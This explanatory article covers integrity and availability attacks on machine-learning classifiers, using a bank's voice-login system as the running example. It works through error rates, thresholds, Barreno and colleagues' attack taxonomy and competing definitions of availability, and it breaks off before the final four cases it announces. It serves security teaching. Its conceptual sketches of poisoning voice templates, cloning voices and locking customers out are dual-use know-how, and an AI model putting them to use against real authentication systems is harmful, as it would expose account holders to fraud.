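# Integrity and availability attacks on machine learning, explained through biometric authentication

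## How a biometric login decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

Biometric authentication uses a bodily or behavioural trait, such as a face, a fingerprint or a voice, to check that people are who they claim to be. In most current systems, a machine learning model trained on many examples turns the trait into numbers, and a program compares those numbers with a stored record. Because the result is a yes or a no, the login is a classifier, meaning a program that sorts its inputs into classes. The classes here are "the right person" and "somebody else".

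An attacker can harm such a classifier in two ways. Security researchers call it an integrity violation when the attacker gets past the classifier by passing for another person, and an availability violation when the attacker makes it refuse its legitimate users or makes it unusable. Spam filters and network intrusion detectors are vulnerable to both as well. The two are unusually easy to see in a login because, even without an attacker, it sometimes admits the wrong person or turns away the right one, and there are standard ways to measure each kind of mistake.

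### From a phone call to a decision

Telephone banking is a fairly simple example. According to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, a customer of the Irish bank enrols during an ordinary call. The bank checks the caller's identity in the usual way, asks the caller to repeat the phrase "My Voice is my Password", and afterwards confirms by text message that the voice login is ready. HSBC runs a similar scheme in Britain. HSBC's *Telephone banking* instructs new users to ring from a quiet place, off loudspeaker, and say the phrase up to five times.

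The bank cannot usefully compare raw recordings, because nobody says a sentence the same way twice and phone lines add noise of their own. A feature extractor therefore reduces each recording to a list of numbers that should depend on the speaker and on little else. AIB mentions more than 100 characteristics, among them pitch, cadence, accent and the length of the vocal tract. In recent research systems a neural network learns what to extract. Engineers train it on recordings of many speakers until two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. The list that comes out of the enrolment recordings is the template, and the bank keeps it on file. (Banks call it a voiceprint, and speech researchers often prefer "model".)

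On the next call the customer says the phrase again, the extractor produces a new list, and the system scores how well that list matches the template. A higher score means a better match. One common score is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way. Another is the log-likelihood ratio, which *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) describes for non-specialists. To compute it, the system divides the probability of the recording if the claimed person is speaking by its probability if someone else is speaking, then takes the logarithm.

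In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold chosen by the bank or its supplier. It accepts the caller if the score reaches the threshold and refuses otherwise. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online authentication, attribute the need for a threshold to sensor noise and variation in how people present themselves. No two samples match perfectly, so the system has to tolerate some difference, and a tolerance wide enough for the real customer leaves some room for other people. A bank can require more than this score. Wells Fargo, an American bank, stated in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that a customer's voice alone will not open an account. The arithmetic is easier to follow, though, for a login that relies on the score alone.

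The process described so far is verification, in which the caller claims to hold a particular account and the system checks that one claim. HSBC takes the claim from the caller's registered phone number or from account details that the caller enters first. In identification, the system receives a voice without a claimed identity and searches a set of templates for its owner, who may not be in the set. HSBC UK (2020) reported that it also does something similar by checking incoming callers against a library of fraudsters' voices.

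Searching is harder to get right than checking because each extra template adds another chance of a false match. If a single comparison between strangers produces a match once in 1,000 times, a search through 1,000 unrelated voices will produce at least one false match about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000, assuming the comparisons err independently). When the search is through a library of fraudsters' voices, a false match harms an honest customer rather than letting a thief in.

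### Two error rates and one threshold

For any claim, the genuine user is the person whose identity the caller claims, and an impostor is anyone else who claims it. If testers collect many scores from each group and plot them, two humps appear, the impostors' on the left and the genuine users' on the right. Write i(s) for the height of the impostor hump at score s and g(s) for the height of the genuine one, scaled so that each hump has a total area of 1. For a threshold t, the standard error rates are areas under these curves:

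- The false accept rate, FAR(t) = ∫ i(s) ds from t to ∞, is the share of impostor attempts that the login accepts: the part of the impostor hump to the right of the threshold.
- The false reject rate, FRR(t) = ∫ g(s) ds from −∞ to t, is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses: the part of the genuine hump to the left.
- The genuine acceptance rate, GAR(t), is 1 − FRR(t).

FAR is the false positive rate if "positive" means "accepted", though security papers often use "positive" to mean the opposite. Standards bodies use false match and false non-match rates for single comparisons, and FAR and FRR for the whole transaction, which may include several tries. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Under these rules, a transaction in which the sensor never gets a usable sample counts towards FRR but not FAR. Testers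 must also use the same fixed threshold for both rates, because a vendor could otherwise report a tiny FAR from a strict setting and a tiny FRR from a lax one.

An invented voice login shows how the numbers work. Suppose that impostor scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and genuine scores follow one with mean 4.97, both with standard deviation 1, and that the bank sets the threshold at 3.09. If Φ(x) stands for the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, then

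FAR = 1 − Φ(3.09) = 0.001, or 0.1%

FRR = Φ(3.09 − 4.97) = Φ(−1.88) = 0.03, or 3%

and GAR is 97%. When impostors make 1,000 attempts and genuine users make 10,000, one impostor gets in on average and 300 genuine attempts fail. Another threshold would leave the voices and the extractor exactly as they were and still change both counts:

| Threshold | FAR | FRR | Impostors accepted per 1,000 attempts | Genuine attempts refused per 10,000 |
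|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.4% | 10 | 41 |
| 2.485 | 0.65% | 0.65% | 6.5 | 65 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 3% | 1 | 300 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 10.6% | 0.1 | 1,056 |

Raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.72 keeps out nine more impostors in every 10,000 but turns away 756 more genuine attempts in every 10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from admitting an intruder compares with the harm from refusing a genuine user. NIST observes that operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a refused user can often try again or log in another way.

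NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. It also bars voice comparison, so the invented voice login could not qualify whatever its error rates, but the login cannot meet both limits at any threshold either. At a threshold of 3.72, it meets the first limit and misses the second by a wide margin. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To meet both limits, the two humps would have to be about 5.36 standard deviations apart instead of 4.97, which in practice means a better extractor or cleaner recordings.

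Even small error rates can produce many errors at the scale of a bank. HSBC UK counted 8.75 million voice verifications in 2019 and identified more than 17,000 fraudulent calls. At the invented login's rates, 8.75 million successful verifications would come with roughly 270,000 false rejects, and 17 of 17,000 impostor attempts would succeed. These are not HSBC's actual error figures, and many of the rejected callers would get through on a second try. But a bank with this much traffic will hear far more about false rejects than about false accepts, even if each false accept does more damage.

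### One curve, and numbers that try to replace it

Plotting GAR against FAR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point represents the same login at one threshold, and the closer the curve runs to the top left corner, the better the system separates genuine attempts from impostor attempts. A common single-number summary is the equal error rate (EER), the error at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. In the invented login, that threshold is 2.485, halfway between the two means, and the EER is 0.65%. Another common summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random genuine attempt scores higher than a random impostor attempt. Here it is about 0.9998.

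Neither number describes the login as the bank runs it. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) measures how much this matters for seven publicly available matchers for faces, voices, irises and fingerprints. The two voice matchers, both neural networks, had AUCs of 1.000 (after rounding) and 0.975, but with the threshold set for a FAR of 0.1%, the first accepted 94.9% of genuine pairs and the second 45.3%. AUC obscures this difference because it averages over all FARs from 0% to 100%, and 99.9% of that range lies above 0.1%. The range includes thresholds that would admit a fifth or a half of all impostors, which few banks would use.

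In the face test, FaceNet had the higher AUC, but ArcFace had the higher acceptance rate at a FAR of 0.1% (92.2% against 91.4%). That difference in acceptance rate was small, and the significance test resampled pairs of images rather than people, which Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge can understate the uncertainty. The voice result doesn't depend on such a small difference.

The better of the two voice systems, ECAPA-TDNN, had an EER of 0.9%, and its humps were 5.17 standard deviations apart, so the invented login's figures are in a realistic range. At a FAR of 0.1%, two equal bell curves that far apart would refuse only about 1.9% of genuine attempts, but the real system refused 5.1%. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, and the differences matter most in the tails, where banks put their thresholds.

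Tails are also hard to measure. The smallest FAR that a test can resolve is roughly one divided by the number of impostor trials, so 1,000 trials would be too few for the invented login. About 37% of such tests would record no false accepts, and the tester might conclude that the login never accepts impostors.

### Why the rates do not carry over to an attack

To estimate FAR under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a laboratory compares stored samples from one person with another person's template. The person who gave the samples is not trying to get in, and the rules call such a person a zero-effort impostor. They warn that the resulting FAR gives no information about how a product would behave under a dedicated attack. The international vocabulary that the FIDO Alliance follows now uses "non-mated comparison trial" instead of the older "impostor trial", and notes that such trials do not accurately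 model a system facing real impostors. NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical device that the user holds, partly because FAR does not account for deliberate attacks.

A published FAR is an average over pairs of people who are mostly unrelated. The rate is different for an impostor who is not a random stranger, and the published figure does not show it. For example, HSBC's voice login let a BBC reporter's twin, Joe Simmons, into the reporter's account, where he could see balances and recent transactions but could not withdraw money (Biometric Update, *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*). The bank replied that twins have similar voiceprints.

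*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes the general problem in terms of stationarity, the assumption that a classifier's inputs in use follow the same distribution as its inputs in testing. Ordinary performance testing depends on this assumption, and an adversary who adapts to the system violates it. When impostors present a spoof, meaning a fake or copied trait such as a cloned voice, their scores rise while genuine users' scores stay the same. The false acceptance rate (FAR) then rises at every threshold, but the genuine acceptance rate (GAR) does not change, so a bank that monitored only its refusals would not notice the attack.

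Suppose cloned voices in the invented login scored 3.09 on average, with the same spread as other voices. Half of them would get in, which is 500 times the measured FAR, and FRR would still be 3%. A perfect copy would score just as the customer does and get in 97% of the time. Raising the threshold would keep out more clones, but the bank would also refuse more of its own customers.

Bonastre and colleagues describe a speaker verifier with an EER of 2.5% on ordinary (zero-effort) impostors. Its EER rose above 50%, no better than chance, when the test replaced those impostors with the most effective synthetic and converted voices from the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges on detecting fake speech. They warn against reading this as a forecast, since it assumes that every impostor uses one of the best attacks available, and a separate detector might catch many of the fakes.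 That warning is fair, but a test on ordinary impostors can't provide a forecast either, because it doesn't measure how often people will attack or how well.

FRR has the same limitation. Laboratories measure it on volunteers who are trying to get in, with templates that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who corrupts one customer's template or uses up that customer's allowed attempts can raise that customer's refusal rate from 3% to 100% while everyone else's stays at 3%.

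## The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

In 2006, computer scientists at Berkeley published a classification of attacks on machine learning, which they extended in 2010. It draws three distinctions, one of which is whether an attack changes what the system has learned. Corrupting a template in a voice login does this, while a cloned voice can defeat the login without changing it. The researchers had network monitors and spam filters in mind rather than logins, and some of their categories fit a login better than others.

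### From a network monitor to a general scheme

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. Experts traditionally wrote the rules for such programs by hand, but those rules often missed new kinds of break-in, so several research groups had proposed training a detector on examples of normal and hostile traffic. Anyone who can send traffic may then be able to influence what the detector learns. Barreno and colleagues asked whether an adversary could make the detector permit a particular intrusion, and whether an adversary could degrade it so badly that administrators would have to switch it off.

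They also distinguished intrusions from attacks, terms that other researchers often used interchangeably. An intrusion targets the computers behind the detector, while an attack targets the detector's learning component. In a bank, emptying an account would be the intrusion, and whatever made the login accept the thief would be the attack. An attack need not lead to an intrusion, since the attacker may only want the detector to stop working.

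Barreno and colleagues analyse one detector in detail, a deliberately simple one. It represents each network event as a point in space, draws a ball of fixed radius around the average of its training points, and treats anything inside the ball as normal. When it retrains, it adds the new points it has accepted as normal to its training data. An adversary who wants it to accept an event outside the ball can send events that fall on the edge of the ball, on the side nearest the target. The detector accepts these events and includes them in its average, which moves the ball towards the target.

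Each step is smaller than the one before. With n points already in the average, a new point on the edge moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. Adding up the steps gives a lower bound on the adversary's work. To move a ball that rests on N honest points by a distance of D radii takes at least

N(e^D − 1)

attack points, even if no more honest traffic arrives in the meantime. With 100 honest points, that is 172 attack points for one radius, 639 for two and 1,909 for three. This steep growth depends on the detector never discarding old data. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out the price, which is that the detector also becomes slower to follow honest changes in traffic. A voice template that has to keep up with an ageing customer presents its designer with the same choice.

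In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues developed the 2006 sketch into something closer to a theory. They modelled an attack as a game with costs, sorted the published attacks by their taxonomy, and used it to design new attacks on SpamBayes, a working spam filter.

### The three axes

Influence describes what the attacker can do. A causative attack changes the classifier by altering its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training data unchanged and exploits mistakes the classifier already makes, sometimes after probing it with trial inputs.

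The 2010 paper illustrates a causative attack with a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If it learns to treat the earlier message as legitimate, it will be more likely to let the sales pitch through. In an exploratory attack, the spammer would instead disguise the pitch, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, considers causative attacks more fundamental to this field than exploratory ones, because many kinds of system handle deliberately altered inputs badly, but an attacker can teach the wrong thing only to a system that learns.

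A voice login system learns at two stages, when the developer trains the feature extractor and when the bank creates a customer's template. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, count stored templates as part of the training data, so tampering at either stage is a causative attack. Playing a cloned voice to a system that has not been tampered with is an exploratory attack.

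The second axis is the security violation, either integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues derive the pair from two goals of a classifier, keeping attackers away from the system's assets and keeping them from interfering with normal operation. They define availability in different words in the 2006 and 2010 papers.

Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. They treat it separately because it differs in kind from the other two. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of recovering a customer's stored biometric template.

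The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which focus on one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which cover a broad class. Barreno and colleagues describe all three axes as spectrums, especially this one. An attacker might target one customer, the customers of one branch, or everyone.

### The game and its costs

The game has two players, a defender who wants a classifier with few costly errors and an attacker who wants the opposite. For an exploratory attack, it runs as follows:

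1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns training data into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E, which determines the inputs that the classifier will meet in use.
3. A training set X comes from a distribution that the attacker does not control, and the learning procedure produces the classifier f = H(X).
4. The attacker's procedure, which may draw on both X and f, produces a distribution of inputs, and a sample from it becomes the evaluation set E.
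5. The total cost is Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every case in E. Here x is the input, f(x) is the classifier's decision, y is the correct answer, and C is what that combination costs the defender.

For the voice login, H covers the design of the extractor, the method for making templates and the choice of threshold. E is a batch of login attempts, and y records whether each caller was genuine or an impostor.

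The causative game is the same as the exploratory game, except that the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T at step 2, and the training set at step 3 comes from the distribution that A_T produces. The attacker can therefore influence how f is trained, whereas an attacker in the exploratory game can only look for weaknesses in an f that somebody else made.

The defender moves first, so the attacker can design an attack around the defender's choice. Barreno and colleagues assume that attackers know the learning algorithm and often know something about the training data, because overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one. The setting determines how much of f the attacker sees. A caller who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can still probe the login by trying different recordings.

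Influence determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes, violation and specificity, determine the cost function C. In an integrity attack, C is high for hostile inputs that the classifier accepts, and in an availability attack, it is high for legitimate inputs that the classifier rejects. C is high for only a few inputs in a targeted attack and for many in an indiscriminate one. Biggio and colleagues later divided the axes in the same way, placing violation and specificity under the attacker's goal and influence under the attacker's capability.

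Some invented prices show how much the assessment of an attack depends on C. Take the voice login at its usual threshold of 3.09, with 1,000 impostor attempts and 10,000 genuine ones. In one attack, every impostor uses a cloned voice and half of them get in. In another, the attacker has spoiled the extractor's training so that the login refuses half of all genuine attempts. The first set of prices, which might suit a bank worried about theft, is £1,000 for each false accept and £1 for each false reject. The second, which might suit a saboteur who wants to drive the bank's customers away, is £200 for each false reject and nothing for a false accept. Correct decisions cost nothing in either set.

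| | False accepts | False rejects | Total at the bank's prices | Total at the saboteur's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 300 | £1,300 | £60,000 |
| Cloned voices | 500 | 300 | £500,300 | £60,000 |
| Spoiled training | 1 | 5,000 | £6,000 | £1,000,000 |

Under the bank's weights, the clones cause severe harm and the spoiled training causes only minor harm. The saboteur would gain nothing from the clones. The errors in each row are the same under both sets of weights, so the ranking of the attacks depends entirely on the weights in C.

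C can represent an attack's specificity because it can depend on x. Suppose an attacker ruins the template of one company's finance director, who makes 10 of the 10,000 genuine calls. False rejects rise from 300 to about 310, and the overall false reject rate (FRR) rises from 3.0% to 3.1%. A bank that assigned the same cost to every refusal would hardly notice. But if refusing one of the director's calls costs £100,000 and refusing any other call costs £1, those ten refusals account for almost all of the total cost.

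In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker generally gains whatever the defender loses. They do this only to simplify the exposition, and concede that real costs are rarely so exactly opposed. The game can also repeat, with both players remembering earlier rounds and trying to minimise their accumulated costs.

### The voice login in eight cells

The taxonomy has three axes with two options each, which gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrate all eight for a spam filter, and Barreno illustrates them for an intrusion detector. The hypothetical examples below illustrate them for the voice login. Some of these attacks would be much harder to carry out than others.

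| Influence and specificity | Integrity: an impostor gets in | Availability: genuine users cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Slip recordings of the attacker's voice into one customer's template, then log in with that voice | Slip unrelated recordings into one customer's template until it no longer matches the customer |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Label different speakers as one person in the extractor's training data, so that strangers score alike | Label one speaker as several people in the extractor's training data, so that a customer's own recordings score as different |
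| Exploratory, targeted | Clone one customer's voice and call that customer's account | Fail on purpose at one customer's account until the bank locks it |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try one synthetic voice on account after account until some account opens | Fail on purpose at thousands of accounts, or swamp the phone line with calls |

The two cells for exploratory availability fit biometric authentication least well. When the attacker fails on purpose, the classifier correctly rejects an impostor. The customer loses access because a separate rule locks the account after too many failures, and the customer's own voice may never reach the matcher. In the game's terms, f gives the right answer for every attempt it scores, so the harm must come from something outside f.

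The original examples have the same problem. In the spam filter example, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, holiday replies and complaints. None of these is spam, so the filter is right to deliver them. In the intrusion detector example, the attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine. The detector correctly recognises them and then blocks the machine, which is very close to locking an account. Barreno and colleagues also have to reinterpret the third axis here. They note that the flood affects the whole inbox and can't single out particular messages, so they let "targeted" refer to people instead.

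The two causative, indiscriminate cells fit better, though still imperfectly. They describe proper attacks on a learner, but these attacks require access to the extractor's training data, which a person with only a telephone does not have.

### Why attackers seldom use exploratory availability attacks on the learner

Exploratory availability attacks received little attention from the beginning. The 2006 table has one entry for them, which is about finding a set of points that the learner misclassifies. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues observed that there are many such attacks against systems that do not learn, because almost any denial-of-service attack qualifies, but that attacks of this kind on the learning component itself "are not common". They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service and has no control over the training will find easier ways to do it. Four years later, *Security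 Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* applied the taxonomy to a detector of malicious PDF files and gave this class one sentence, which said that such attacks were possible in some applications but not of current interest.

Another reason is probably that, to make an unaltered classifier reject a legitimate input, an attacker must normally change that input, which belongs to somebody else. Huang and colleagues note that outsiders can usually create only hostile data. In network monitoring, an attacker can avoid this limitation. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) gives the example of an attacker who sends junk that sets off false alarms. The attacker creates this input, and because it is harmless, each alarm is an error.

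That route is not available against a login. An attacker can send harmless network traffic, but only the account holder can make a genuine attempt to log in to the account. To make an unaltered matcher falsely reject a genuine attempt, the attacker would have to interfere with the customer's own call, perhaps by playing noise in the customer's room or on the line.

The remark about rarity is out of date in one respect. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, lists resource-latency attacks under availability and classes them as exploratory. In these attacks, the attacker crafts inputs that make a deployed model slower or more expensive to run. Barreno and colleagues had foreseen a similar attack on spam filters that examined attached pictures. Examining pictures took far longer than reading text, so a flood of them could delay the mail. Such attacks target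 the learned component, but they use up its computing resources rather than cause it to make errors.

### Whether the axes are independent

According to the 2010 paper, each dimension "operates independently", which is why there are at least eight distinct classes. This is true in the sense that one can ask about influence, violation and specificity separately, because in the game, whether A_T exists is a separate question from the shape of C. The claim would be more useful if it also meant that an analyst could infer nothing about one axis from the others, but the evidence is against that.

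The changes an attacker can make to the training data often limit which violation is feasible. Huang and colleagues found this when planning attacks on SpamBayes, which learns from messages its users have labelled. Users are hard to trick into labelling spam as legitimate, but they may well label a scrambled message with some spam-like content as spam. The researchers therefore developed availability attacks, judging it unrealistic to attempt integrity attacks that relied on users labelling spam as legitimate. Both kinds of attack were potentially feasible against a network monitor that learned from unlabelled traffic.

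The defender's choice of algorithm can also affect whether an attack violates integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues describe two attacks by Newsome, Karp and Song on Polygraph, a detector that learned to recognise viruses that change their form. Both attacks put irrelevant features into the hostile examples that Polygraph trained on. One of its learners flagged only traffic that contained every feature the hostile examples shared, so later viruses evaded it by leaving out the irrelevant ones. This was an integrity violation. Another learner treated each feature as a piece of evidence, and the attack caused an availability violation because the learner began to block harmless traffic that contained the irrelevant features.

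A theorem that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 covers all four causative cells. If a learner must keep its error rate below ε, an attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent it from doing so. For a target of 1%, just under 1% of the examples is enough. The theorem applies to a particular mathematical model of learning, which not every system fits, and it does not distinguish between kinds of error. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) likewise describes integrity and availability attacks as "closely related in goal and method".

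An attack on a login system can violate both integrity and availability. Roli and colleagues simulated an attacker who gradually replaces a victim's face template with the attacker's own image. As the attacker's chance of getting in rose, the victim's fell. They call the victim's refusals a side effect, since their attacker wanted entry. Classifying attacks by their goal is a reasonable way to save the taxonomy, but the bank still has to deal with both violations. The assumption of opposed costs also fails here, because the thief gains nothing when the victim is refused and may suffer if the victim complains.

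Changing the threshold can convert one kind of violation into the other. Suppose someone poisons the extractor of the voice login so that impostors' scores rise by 1 on average and genuine scores stay the same. At the old threshold of 3.09, the false accept rate (FAR) rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, and the false reject rate (FRR) remains at 3%. If the bank notices and raises the threshold to 4.09, FAR returns to 0.1% but FRR rises to about 19%. The attack is the same in both cases, but the bank's response determines whether the system accepts more impostors or rejects more genuine users.

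Specificity also affects the two violations differently, because a broad goal makes an integrity attack easier and an availability attack harder. In the 2006 table, an indiscriminate integrity attack has to permit "at least one intrusion", whereas an indiscriminate availability attack has to create enough errors to make the learner unusable. In the invented login, an impostor with an ordinary voice has a 0.1% chance of opening one chosen account but, by the same arithmetic as for a search through 1,000 voices, about a 63% chance of opening at least one account in 1,000, while a saboteur who wants to lock out 1,000 customers must succeed 1,000 times.

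Finally, an attacker can use one kind of violation to cause the other. Barreno and colleagues point out that a spammer may want a filter to reject legitimate mail so that its owner turns it off and sees the spam. A bank facing many complaints might respond less drastically by lowering its threshold, which would let in more impostors. A single round of the game cannot represent this sequence because the defender chooses only once. In the repeated version, the bank's reaction to the first attack becomes its opening move in the next round.

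## What counts as a false positive, and the rival definitions of availability

In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, integrity attacks cause false negatives and availability attacks usually cause false positives. People who work on biometric logins would expect the reverse, since the false accept rate (FAR) is a false positive rate. Barreno and colleagues call malicious inputs "positive", while biometrics researchers use the word for matches. The word "availability" causes more lasting confusion, because researchers have given it at least five meanings, and some attacks on a login fit one of them but not another.

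### Opposite names for the same error

Barreno and colleagues wrote their 2010 paper about detectors, which look for attacks, so a positive is a malicious input, much as a positive medical test indicates disease. A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags, and a false negative is an intrusion that it lets through.

A login checks whether the user is the right person, so a positive is an acceptance. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) follows this convention when it gives false positives in face recognition as an example of an attack on the integrity of authentication. If a cloned voice opens a customer's account, the bank's engineers will record a false positive, but someone who thinks of the login as a detector of impostors will record a false negative.

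Both conventions can appear in one product. A login may run a matcher alongside a liveness detector, a second classifier that tries to reject spoofs. ID R&D makes such detectors, and in Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test* it warns against inconveniencing users with false positives, meaning real customers whom the detector mistakes for fakes. Those errors turn customers away, whereas a false positive from the matcher lets an impostor in.

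Even teaching material can confuse false positives with false negatives. *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (2025), an open textbook from eCampusOntario, correctly defines an availability attack on a spam filter as one that increases false positives. Its example, however, is a ham (legitimate mail) class "flooded with spam cases". Spam classified as ham is a false negative, so the example describes an integrity attack. It could still be called an availability attack because an inbox full of spam is useless to its owner, but then false negatives have caused the loss of availability, and the textbook's definition is wrong instead of its example.

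### When the attacker wants no match

A watch-list is a set of templates of people whom the operator wants to find or stop, such as HSBC's library of fraudsters' voices. The matcher may be the same one that the login uses, but here a match counts against the person, so an attacker on the list wants a low score. The two kinds of error therefore have the same effects as in the spam filter. If a known fraudster disguises their voice and the system finds no match, the false negative lets the attacker through. If the system mistakes an honest customer for a fraudster, the false positive may lead the bank to turn away a legitimate user.

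| System | A positive is | The attacker gets through | A legitimate user is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter or intrusion detector | A hostile input | False negative | False positive |
| Login matcher | The claimed person | False positive | False negative |
| Liveness detector | A spoof | False negative | False positive |
| Watch-list | A listed person | False negative | False positive |

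Biometrics researchers call the two aims impersonation and evasion. An impersonator tries to look like another specific person, while an evader tries not to look like themselves. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a test of software that looks for spoofs in pictures of faces. NIST, which ran the test, says it covered both scenarios, with 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine types of attack.

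ID R&D's chief executive, Alexey Khitrov, told Biometric Update that the evasion scenario does not apply to developers who secure remote onboarding, where people open accounts online. He is right if the system only checks whether an applicant matches an identity document. But a bank that also checks applicants against known fraudsters does have an evasion problem.

Some standard error rates have names that distinguish the two aims without using "positive" or "negative". A list of abbreviations on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech information service on product rules, includes an "impostor attack presentation accept rate" and a "concealer attack presentation non-identification rate". An impostor succeeds when the system accepts them, and a concealer succeeds when the system fails to identify them.

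Machine learning researchers use "evasion" more broadly. In NIST's own guide to attack terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025, which shares its main title with the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) apply it to any altered input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. One of their examples is the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. Showing a picture of somebody else is evasion in this guide but impersonation in the test by Ngan and colleagues.

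### Who gains access, and who loses it

In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues define an integrity violation as one that lets the adversary access the service or resource the classifier protects, and an availability violation as one that denies legitimate users that access. These definitions don't depend on which outcome is called positive. They suggest a general rule that an attack violates integrity when someone gains access the system should have withheld, and availability when someone loses access it should have given.

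The cloned voice gives an attacker access to an account, so it violates integrity whether the engineers call the error a false positive or a false negative. The disguised fraudster also violates integrity, by gaining the use of a phone line that the bank meant to close to them. The honest customer whom the watch-list flags loses access, which is an availability violation. When an attacker replaces a customer's template with their own, the attacker gains access and the customer loses it, so the attack violates both integrity and availability.

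An attack violates integrity only if it gives the attacker access, so other kinds of profit don't count. Barreno and colleagues imagine a dishonest merchant who gets a detector to block a competitor's customers as intruders. The merchant may make money from this but gains no access to anything. The attack violates availability because the customers lose access to the competitor's shop.

The rule can sort outcomes only after somebody has decided who ought to have access. This is easy to decide for a bank account, but harder for a camera that searches a street for faces on a police list, where the police and a passer-by in dark glasses may disagree about whether the passer-by was entitled to walk past unrecognised.

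### Five meanings of "availability"

The oldest definition, given by Barreno and colleagues in 2006, is based on the amount of error. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". They call this a broader class than integrity attacks. Read literally, the definition would exclude an attack that makes a login system refuse half of its customers but admit no impostors, because all the errors are of one kind. They probably did not mean it that strictly, since their example is an intrusion detector that rejects many legitimate web connections.

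By 2010 the emphasis had moved from the amount of error to its effect, and availability attacks were defined as those that "cause denial of service, usually via false positives". The word "usually" leaves room for attacks that need not cause any classifier errors, such as flooding an inbox or slowing down a spam filter by making it examine pictures. Huang and colleagues' 2011 paper uses both versions, repeating the 2006 wording and, further down the same page, explaining availability as a denial of service in which the system filters out benign inputs.

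Biggio and colleagues shifted the emphasis again, away from errors, by defining availability by whether legitimate users can reach the service. They add that an availability violation "can also" cause the classifier to mistake legitimate samples for malicious ones, so under their definition misclassification is possible but not required.

In NIST's 2025 guide, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as interference with other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. A login that gives the right answer after ten minutes would fail this test. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) makes a similar point by dividing availability between two stages. At the training stage, availability means that training can produce a usable model, and at the inference stage, it means that the finished system answers on demand and in good time.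 Floods of dummy requests and resource-latency attacks threaten availability at the inference stage.

None of these definitions specifies how much delay counts. The spam filter SpamBayes can label a message "unsure", and Barreno and colleagues group such messages with legitimate mail because the user will still see them. When Huang and colleagues measured their attacks on the same filter, they plotted the legitimate messages marked as spam separately from those marked as either unsure or spam. A bank faces the same choice if it sends callers with middling scores to a human agent. These customers still get into their accounts, but an attack that sent every caller to an agent would make the voice login useless.

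The fifth meaning comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker feeds a system crafted data to learn from. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) defines an availability attack, without reference to users, as one that degrades a model's overall accuracy on test data. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) refers to attacks that keep users from a system's normal functionality, but describes the attacker's goal as a model that is "inconsistent or unreliable".

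Papernot and colleagues had used the same phrase five years earlier, but they warned that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system around the model. They give the example of a self-driving car. An input that makes its vision model trigger an immediate stop produces a wrong output like any other, but if the stopped car blocks a motorway, it denies service to everyone behind it. Test accuracy is a poor guide to availability because it can be measured on a model in isolation, such as a feature extractor on a developer's computer that has no customers to serve.

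### Cases on which the definitions disagree

All five meanings cover the clearest case, a poisoned login that refuses 40% of all genuine attempts, if we read the 2006 wording generously. They differ on the following four cases.

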